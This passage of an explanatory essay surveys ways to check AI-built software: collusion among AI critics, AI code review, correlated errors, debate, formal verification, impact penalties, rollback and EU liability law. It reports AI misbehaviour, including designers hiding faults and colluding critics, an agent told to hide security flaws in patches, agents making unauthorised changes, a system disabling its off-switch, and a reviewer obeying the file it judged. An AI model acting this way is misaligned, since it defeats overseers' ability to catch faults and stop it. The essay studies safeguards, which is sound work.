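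Drexler answers that such collusion is fragile. It is harder when there are many systems rather than a few, when they differ from one another, when each makes a single decision without seeing what the others do, and when one refusal is enough to ruin the plan. Developers already have ordinary reasons to prefer these conditions, since different critics notice different faults. A frozen service with no memory also can't reciprocate earlier help from another system.

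The hospital could ask five services from different developers to look for faults in the program, and delay delivery if any of them found something serious. A designer that had hidden something would need all five to keep quiet about it, and would have no way to make a deal with them.

Brilliant systems might work out that the others exist and try to cooperate without communicating, but Drexler argues that they would also work out that the others are unlike themselves and that cooperating is risky. That seems right if the systems really do differ. But five reviewers with the same blind spot can miss the same fault without colluding.

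### Reviews that name the fault and pass it

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) describes an early demonstration of AI criticism at OpenAI. People inserted bugs into code that an AI model had written and described each bug as a reviewer would, and OpenAI trained a critic on these examples. The critic caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

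In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave current models a harder task. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches, or proposed fixes, that AI agents had written for the web framework Django. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 counted as wrong, nearly all because they failed stricter tests. The reviewers could read the code and run tests of their own. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before it answers.

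The largest model, Opus, accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. The smallest, Haiku, accepted 78% and 51%. Opus rejected only two of the 35 correct patches at any setting. If one patch in six is wrong, review by Opus at high effort raises the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83% to 91%, for about 12 cents a review. This is cheap and useful, though many wrong patches are still accepted.

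Across all models and settings, reviewers accepted a wrong patch 290 times. In 111 of those reviews, the model had described the defect that made the patch wrong, and in another 64 it had described part of the defect.

The models may have been right to accept many of the wrong patches. An AI model later compared the tests with the original requests and judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the request didn't call for the behaviour the stricter test checked. Without those 32, too few patches remain to show that extra effort helps. Only six wrong patches clearly broke the request, and Opus at high effort accepted one of them.

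A reviewer might warn, for example, that the shortest-first rule could leave long operations waiting indefinitely, but still pass the program because the hospital never asked for a limit on waiting. If the hospital automated the process and kept only the verdict, it would lose that warning.

### Faults that people find and faults that AI finds

Coding agents' instruction files are harder to check, because no test can show whether a rule is needed or out of date. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, collected 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised about changes to such files, and asked three AI products to review the same changes with access to the whole project. OpenCode raised 3.9% of the concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%. Together, the three raised 6.9%.

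A match had to make the same point in the same direction, and the products got no credit for finding faults that people had missed. Yang and colleagues also cite tests on ordinary code in which single AI tools found 20% to 77% of known problems. So the low scores apply to this kind of file, not to AI review in general.

They also sorted the comments that people and AI reviewers had made on these files in real projects. These are some of the categories:

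| Concern | Share of human comments | Share of AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Something the agent needs is missing | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| A statement about the project is wrong | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| The rule is too trivial to be useful | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| The rule shouldn't exist at all | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| The rule conflicts with another rule or file | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Spelling, formatting or layout | 2.8% | 19.0% |

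AI reviewers did best when they could compare the text with something else. They seldom checked whether a rule should be there at all. The hospital's note about the sorting order is tidy and true, so an AI reviewer would probably leave it alone. A coding agent may also load the file as its own instructions before reviewing it, and Yang and colleagues report cases where the reviewer followed the rules it was supposed to judge.

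AI reviewers look much stronger on scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three models of late 2025. The best human reviewer of each paper was correct 92% of the time, and the models 82% to 86%. But the models' correct criticisms were more often important. Counting only criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported, GPT-5.2 scored 60% and the best human reviewer 48%. (The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, which may have helped by leaving out their weaker ones.)

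About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human reviewer had made. Some came from work that busy people tend to skip, such as reading the submitted code. One AI reviewer ran a chemistry paper's calculation on an awkward input and showed that it crashed. The scientists also found 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews. The models often didn't know the conventions of a narrow field, lost track of long supplementary files, or exaggerated small problems.

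People and AI reviewers complement each other quite well, but adding more AI reviewers brings less variety than adding more people. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers, both criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from two AI models and 3% of pairs from two people.

### Errors that independent authors share

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. They hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking a majority vote. If the versions failed independently, two would rarely fail at once.

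Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program gave correct answers on more than 99% of a million test inputs. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

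Some parts of the problem were harder for everyone, so students made the same mistakes without copying from each other. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which must be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student remembered only one of the two cases.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, using different coding tools, models and programming languages. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 115 shared failures, but there were 429. The most common fault concerned whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. For example, a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. Many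 programs calculated the second circle when they needed the first, so they would have wrongly concluded that these points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

Voting still helped, as a single program failed an average of 387 times per million inputs and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that across 224 programming problems, a vote among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When the same model had written all the programs, the figure fell below 30%. That supports Drexler's preference for different systems, though failures were far from independent even with different models.

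The same thing happens when AI models judge instead of write. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, together they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. With endless further judges of the same kind, the figure would never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, though independence would have made a unanimous verdict almost certain to be right. People often disagree about such sentences themselves, but Kohli found about the same figure on a quite different task.

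Better models may not stop AI reviewers from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%.

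But on 98% of those questions, at least one of the 15 was right. A vote discards a lone correct answer, whereas Drexler's arrangement needs only one critic to object. Adding a second critic caught more of the 55 wrong Django patches. Opus at medium effort rejected 29, and Haiku at high effort rejected 27, including five that Opus had let through, so together they caught 34. If their errors had been independent, they would have caught about 42.

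Someone then has to decide whether the lone critic is right, and that person may understand the program less well than any of the critics.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a way to make that decision easier. One AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person judges. The attacker has an incentive to find the weakest point, and the exchange narrows until the judge only has to settle one small question.

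Suppose Alice and Bob, two AI systems, disagree about what a simulation of the hospital's waiting list shows after a million steps. Alice states what the computer's memory contained at the halfway point. Bob says which half contains the error, Alice states the contents halfway through that half, and so on. After 20 rounds only one step remains, and the judge can work out that step by hand.

Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only fairly short calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, though it might need an astronomical amount of time. The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge gets the last small question right.

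Real debaters have limits, and a dishonest one can exploit them. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. Bob runs a fast test and learns that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice then divides all possible factors into a thousand ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but finding the factors of so long a number may take too much computation, so he can't say which claim is false and loses the debate even though he was right. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has also appeared in experiments.

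In a 2024 version of debate by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an honest debater doesn't need extraordinary computing power, because debaters must write out the entire argument in a form that people could check. The drawback is that a programmer would have to document how every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to keep the narrowing. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. Bob wins if neither can find a flaw. For example, if Bob gives each of the thousand ranges a 99.9% chance of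 being empty, and Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, she can't show that any of his numbers is wrong.

The paper proves that an honest prover with a suitable argument can beat any dishonest estimator. It also proves that an honest estimator can, on average, beat a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover does.

A suitable argument has to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't overturn the conclusion. An argument that needs a thousand claims to all be true isn't stable, so Alice could lose with it even if her number were prime. The method deliberately errs on the side of rejecting good arguments. For the hospital's program, Alice would do better to offer many overlapping tests, so that some doubt about any one of them wouldn't defeat her case.

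The results also assume that the judge answers the small questions correctly, and that training produces debaters who play the game well. Debate also doesn't create knowledge that neither side has, so if neither debater thinks of a doubled waiting list, the judge won't hear about it.

The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of the authors found and corrected the error. Mathematicians regularly make such mistakes, which is a reason to have a machine check a proof.

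### A specification and a proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Here is a small program that finds the longest wait, in weeks, on the hospital's list:

```
def longest(waits):
    r = waits[0]
    for w in waits:
        if w > r:
            r = w
    return r
```

For every non-empty list of waits, the specification requires the result to be on the list and at least as long as every wait on it.

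The proof shows that throughout the loop, r is on the list and is at least as long as every wait the program has read so far. This is true at the start, because r is the first wait and the loop hasn't read any yet. When the program reads a wait w that is longer than r, it sets r to w, which is on the list and longer than every wait before it. If w isn't longer than r, r stays the same and is already at least as long as w. At the end, the program has read the whole list, so both parts of the specification hold.

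This proof covers lists of every length, whereas a test covers only one list. For larger programs, people write the proof in the language of a proof checker such as Lean or Isabelle, which checks each step. Unless the checker itself has a fault, it rejects a false proof even if the author is careless or hostile. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof about one program.

### What seL4 cost and what it covered

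The classic example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls a computer's memory and decides what other programs may do. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that 8,700 lines of C code do what the kernel's specification requires. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of code. Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years, while the proof took around 20, including the development of tools and methods. At that rate, proving the hospital's ten thousand lines would take about 23 person-years.

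Testing had found 16 faults in the C code, and verification found another 144. But in their proof, Klein and colleagues had to assume that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of low-level code worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for errors in such assumptions in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They examined three verified systems in which several computers work together and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified part to the network, the disk or the operating system. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. The researchers found none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

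### Cheaper proofs

AI is reducing the work that formal verification takes, because a model can write a proof and try again each time a checker rejects it. Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at Cambridge, predicted in December 2025 that this would make formal verification mainstream.

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-produced disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and the disproof passed Lean's check. The researcher Sophie Huiberts reported it in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), and Gil Kalai in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...* (November 2026). The conjecture was that, for flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions, the number of edges needed to get from one corner to any other is at most some fixed power of the number of sides. A cube in d dimensions has 2d sides and 2^d corners, but d edges are always enough.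 The disproof means that no fixed power is enough for every shape. (The original Hirsch conjecture, which Francisco Santos disproved in 2010, set a much tighter limit.) Anyone who relies on a result that Lean has checked can skip the argument, but still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they care about.

AI models are getting better at writing programs with formal proofs. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically, 44% in a verified form of Rust and 27% in Lean. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Newer models are probably better. But most of the benchmark's tasks were small, and each came with its specification, so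 we can't estimate from them what something like seL4 would cost.

### Whether the specification is right

Suppose someone forgot the second part of the specification for the longest wait, so that the result only had to be at least as long as every wait on the list. A program that always returned a million weeks would then pass, with a valid proof for any list a hospital could have.

The shortest-first rule could also have had a valid proof. If the specification required the program to put the shortest operations first, a proof would show that it always did, including in year six.

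It might have helped if the hospital had asked for a different proof, such as one that nobody would wait more than eighteen weeks. No program can ensure this if too many patients arrive, so the proof would have needed an assumption, such as that each week's new operations fit into that week's operating time. The developers would have had to write this assumption down, and someone at the hospital could have asked what would happen if it stopped being true, although they couldn't have learned from the proof that a neighbouring hospital was going to close.

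AI reviewers can help here too, for example by looking for absurd programs that satisfy a specification. But they were weak at spotting omissions in instruction files, where the best of the three products raised only 27 of the 648 concerns people had about something missing. The hospital's staff would still have to notice that nobody had set a limit on how long a patient could wait.

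## Limiting lasting effects directly

If the coding service avoided all drastic side effects, including ones that no specification mentions, nobody would have to think of setting a limit on waiting. Researchers have tried to build this into the objective with an impact penalty, which lowers a system's score if it changes the world more than its task requires.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the score for each action as

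r − β × d

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world now differs from a baseline, and β is the weight on that difference. The baseline is usually the world as it would have been if the system had done nothing. A robot crossing a room should walk around a vase, because the detour costs little and a broken vase adds to d. A robot making an omelette should still break the eggs, because the reward is worth the penalty.

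### Choosing a baseline

The starting state of the world is a poor baseline for measuring an AI's effects, because the world also changes by itself. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a robot in a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. With the starting state as the baseline and certain measures of difference, the robot took the sushi off the belt to stop the diner from eating it, which would have been irreversible.

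Comparing with a world in which the robot never acts solves this problem but creates another. In a second test, the robot earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell. The vase would have broken without the robot, so an intact vase counted as a difference. The robot therefore collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

The baseline that worked best compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot is penalized once for each change and gains nothing by reversing it later. But doing nothing can itself cause harm. If a driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes, and compared with that crash, spilling coffee in the car adds nothing to the penalty.

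### Measuring the difference

The simplest measure is whether the system could still get back to the baseline. This gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead looks at every possible situation s and averages

max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

where R is 1 if the system could reach s from there and 0 if it couldn't. (A fuller version also counts how long it would take.) Suppose a robot could arrange a room in ten ways. If pushing a box sideways rules out one of them, d is 0.1. If pushing it into a corner rules out six, d is 0.6.

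Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, uses other goals in place of situations. For each extra goal i, Qᵢ is the best score the system could still expect on that goal. The penalty for an action is the sum over all the extra goals of

|Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|.

If a system could score 10 on each of three goals after doing nothing, and 4, 10 and 13 after an action, the penalty for that action is 6 + 0 + 3 = 9. Turner and colleagues divide this by the total score after doing nothing, here 30, and multiply by a weight λ. Gains count as well as losses, so the penalty also applies when a system becomes more powerful or avoids being switched off. In small grid worlds, using five randomly generated goals was enough to prevent side effects that nobody had listed.

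### The vase that breaks after the episode

Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps. At step 19 the robot clears a table by putting a vase on a moving belt, and at step 22 the vase falls off and breaks. When the episode ends, the vase is whole and the robot could still lift it off the belt. The relative reachability penalty measured at step 20 is therefore zero, and nobody measures it again.

Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by simulating two futures from each action:

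| Step | The robot puts the vase on the belt, then does nothing | The robot does nothing at step 19 or later |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Whole, on the belt | Whole, on the table |
| 21 | Whole, on the belt | Whole, on the table |
| 22 | Broken | Whole, on the table |

The futures differ at step 22, so the robot pays at step 19, when it can still choose differently.

The size of the benefit depends on a discount factor γ, which makes later steps count for less. All the steps from K onward have a combined weight of γ^K. If each step is a day and γ is 0.99, everything after the first five years has a weight of 0.99^1825, or about one part in a hundred million. Raising γ to 0.9999 increases this weight to 0.83, but then the simulation has to be accurate for many years.

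Comparing an action with waiting just one step can greatly understate the action's effect. Turner and colleagues give the example of a system that has two steps in which to disable its off-switch. Disabling the switch now looks little different from waiting one step, because the system could still disable it on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.996, the penalty is 1, whereas a comparison with actually being shut down would give 250. They therefore recommend simulating further ahead, but their version compares the futures at only one later step and can miss anything that happens after it.

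In their set-up, every Qᵢ also falls to zero when the episode ends, because the system can't pursue any goal after that. If delivering the scheduling program ended the coding service's episode, the programs with five-digit and ten-digit operation numbers would receive the same final penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues computed the baselines in their experiments with a perfect model of a tiny world. The hospital would need a model of its patients, its staff and the hospitals nearby, both with the new program and without it. The model would only have to give a doubled waiting list a reasonable probability, not predict that a nearby hospital would close. But anyone who had included a doubled waiting list in the model could have found the fault during review by running the program on such a list.

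Exact relative reachability also requires too much computation, because it compares every pair of situations. Forty yes-or-no facts about a hospital give about a trillion possible situations and 10^24 pairs.

### Low-impact AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted a penalty that would restrain even a very powerful system. Their objective is

U = u − μR

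where u is the score for the task, R is the impact and μ is the weight. They put an upper limit on u, so that no amount of success can pay for unlimited impact. The baseline is a world in which the AI never started. To make that a real possibility, the signal that starts the AI passes through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it.

R compares the two worlds on millions or billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. A system that took control of the world's resources would presumably change many of these facts.

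One objection is that people build an AI system because they want it to change something. They could start with μ so high that the system does nothing, then lower it until the system does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that there may be no value of μ at which the system is both useful and safe. Even the news that the AI had done something might affect economic policy or later AI research.

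They suggest leaving the system's message out of R, so that R penalizes only the effects the system has by other routes. This would discourage the coding service from taking over another department's servers. But they add that the method "does not make the message O itself safe", and in the hospital's case the message is the scheduling program.

A narrower exemption covers only a result that could have happened anyway. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand shares, and a year later people announce that it did better than all the others. A random choice would have succeeded one time in a thousand. R compares the world where the AI succeeded with a world where a lucky guess did, so the AI is penalized for any other difference it makes. The hospital could use this exemption to choose among thirty-two existing programs, but not to get a new one, because ten thousand lines of random code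 would practically never work.

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes the aim as making a system do its task and nothing else, and says that this is hard to express formally. It is especially hard when the task itself has large effects. A fair scheduling program and one that used the shortest-first rule would each change the dates of most of the hospital's 33,000 operations a year, so a penalty based on the number of changed dates would hardly distinguish them. Designers could penalize harmful changes more heavily, but they would have to know which changes hurt patients.

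Armstrong and Levinstein also note that many low-impact systems could have a large impact together, as the thousand small changes to the hospital's program might. They suggest making each system indifferent to what the others do, but call this a patch for one problem rather than a general solution.

### Trials with language-model agents

AI agents still often do more than people ask. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets.

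Models made a change that the user hadn't authorised in 15.2% of runs, such as replying to the wrong email or cancelling a whole series of meetings instead of one. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the share was 12.8% overall and 4.1% when the request was clear. Most models did worst on ambiguous requests, where they should have asked a question first.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted attainable utility preservation to such agents by replacing the extra goals with scores from ten weaker AI reviewers. An agent wrote three patches for each of 300 software problems, each with a different amount of work. About half the time, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The baseline was the patch with the least work, and a patch's penalty was the total difference between the reviewers' scores for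 it and for the baseline. After each choice, the method adjusted the penalty's weight based on whether the chosen patch had a flaw, to keep flaws near a target rate.

| Method | Chosen patches with a hidden flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| Penalty with a 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Penalty with a 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Always the patch with the least work | 0% | 12.0% |

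The method stayed close to its targets, but it lost most of the benefit of the thorough patches. It also depends on harm being discovered reasonably soon. Overman and Bayati prove a limit on the average rate of harm. If harm is discovered D decisions late, that limit rises by about D/t after t decisions. If the hospital makes 1,000 changes a year and faults take five years to appear, D is 5,000. After 5,000 changes, the delay adds about 1 to the limit, so the theorem would hold even if every change were harmful. Overman and Bayati say that the method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes.

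A simpler approach is to penalise particular actions. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a small model on computer tasks and subtracted points for destructive commands, such as deleting a database. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, while the success rate stayed at roughly 10%. In a separate test, agents trained with the penalty but no reward for finishing the task never succeeded. The penalty works only for actions that a program can recognise as bad, so it would not cover an action such as sorting a list by length.

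Developers can also block an action until someone confirms it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damage correct work after a user wrongly accuses them of a mistake. This damage fell by about 72% when destructive commands were blocked until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time.

### Limits on the artifact

All these methods act on the system while it runs. People can also limit the artifact once it exists, and several of the usual ways of doing so don't require anyone to foresee the particular fault.

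| Method | Suits | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Software and manufactured goods | The fault appearing among the first users |
| Expiry date | Access keys, licensed programs, models that a company hosts | Users being unable to remove the date |
| Rollback | Private files, databases, programs with saved versions | Nobody outside having acted on the change |
| Recall | Manufactured goods and installed apps | Owners hearing about the recall and responding |
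| Named maintainer | Anything that one organisation keeps running | The person having time, authority and a successor |

In a staged release, using many sites can partly make up for a short trial. Suppose a hospital has a 2% chance each year of its waiting list doubling. If these doublings are independent, a one-year trial has an 18% chance of including at least one with ten similar hospitals, and an 87% chance with a hundred. But adding hospitals doesn't help a one-year trial find problems that take longer than a year to appear, such as five-digit operation numbers running out after three years.

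An expiry date forces someone to review a system. If the hospital's program stopped working every two years unless someone renewed it, the staff would regularly have occasion to test it on the current waiting list. They would also need a warning and another way to schedule operations, because stopping without notice would be the same fault as running out of numbers. Short-lived credentials, digital keys that stop working after minutes or hours, apply this idea to access. They would have limited how long the login details that Mythos 5 obtained worked, but not what it did before they expired.

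Rollback means restoring an earlier state. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for an exact rollback. Somebody must have a complete record of the earlier state, the person or agent restoring it must already have the authority to do so, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. The hospital could reinstall last month's program in an evening, but patients have already made plans around the new schedules. Restoring a saved file can also erase what a colleague added later, as happened in the paper's tests.

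Few AI agents can roll back what they have done. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works, and ways to undo effects on the outside world were rarer still. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better model can't make an action easier to undo after taking it. Developers have to change the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel an order or by delaying steps that nobody can reverse.

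A named maintainer can make the other methods work. At the hospital, this person would read complaints, repeat the tests each year and have the authority to turn the program off. Over ten years the job will probably pass to someone else, so the hospital has to name a successor before the first maintainer leaves.

These methods are much less effective for a published text or a model whose files are public. Nobody can make readers forget a text, and users can delete any code in the model that checks a date. With a self-copying design such as a phage, even the first stage of a release may be too large, and the copies have no owners who could respond to a recall. Biologists can make some bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, which works like an expiry date, but mutations may remove the dependence.

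### Responsibility after release

The law can hold someone responsible for an artifact long after the run that produced it has stopped. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets new rules on compensation for people harmed by defective products. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. (The original text said December 9, but a correction published in May 2026 changed it.) Older products remain under the previous directive from 1985.

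The new directive explicitly counts software as a product, along with digital files that machines use to make physical objects. Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, lists AI systems and software that companies provide as an online service among the products the directive covers. Free and open-source software is exempt if people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. The definition of a product doesn't mention advice or other text, so the directive probably wouldn't cover a bad report.

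Manufacturers can often avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. Under the European Union's directive, they can't use this defence for defects in software they still control, including defects caused by a failure to supply updates needed for safety. The ability to supply updates counts as control. A company that maintains the hospital's program therefore stays responsible for its safety, while one that hands over the code and has no way to update it may still be able to use the defence.

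A patient whose health got worse because of repeated postponements could claim for the injury, but would have to show that the program was defective. Courts would ask what safety people were entitled to expect and whether the hospital's use of the program was reasonably foreseeable. The manufacturer could reply that the program did what the hospital ordered. If a defect is too difficult to prove for technical reasons, a court can presume it once the patient has shown that it is likely. The hospital might itself be the manufacturer, because the definition includes organisations that develop a product for their own use.

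Other rules require companies to act sooner. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report security flaws that attackers are exploiting (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). The shortest-first rule isn't a security flaw, so this duty wouldn't apply to it.

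The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market or into service, or after 25 years if an injury takes a long time to appear. A patient harmed in year eleven usually couldn't claim, even if the hospital was still running the program every night. Substantially modifying the program would restart the ten years.
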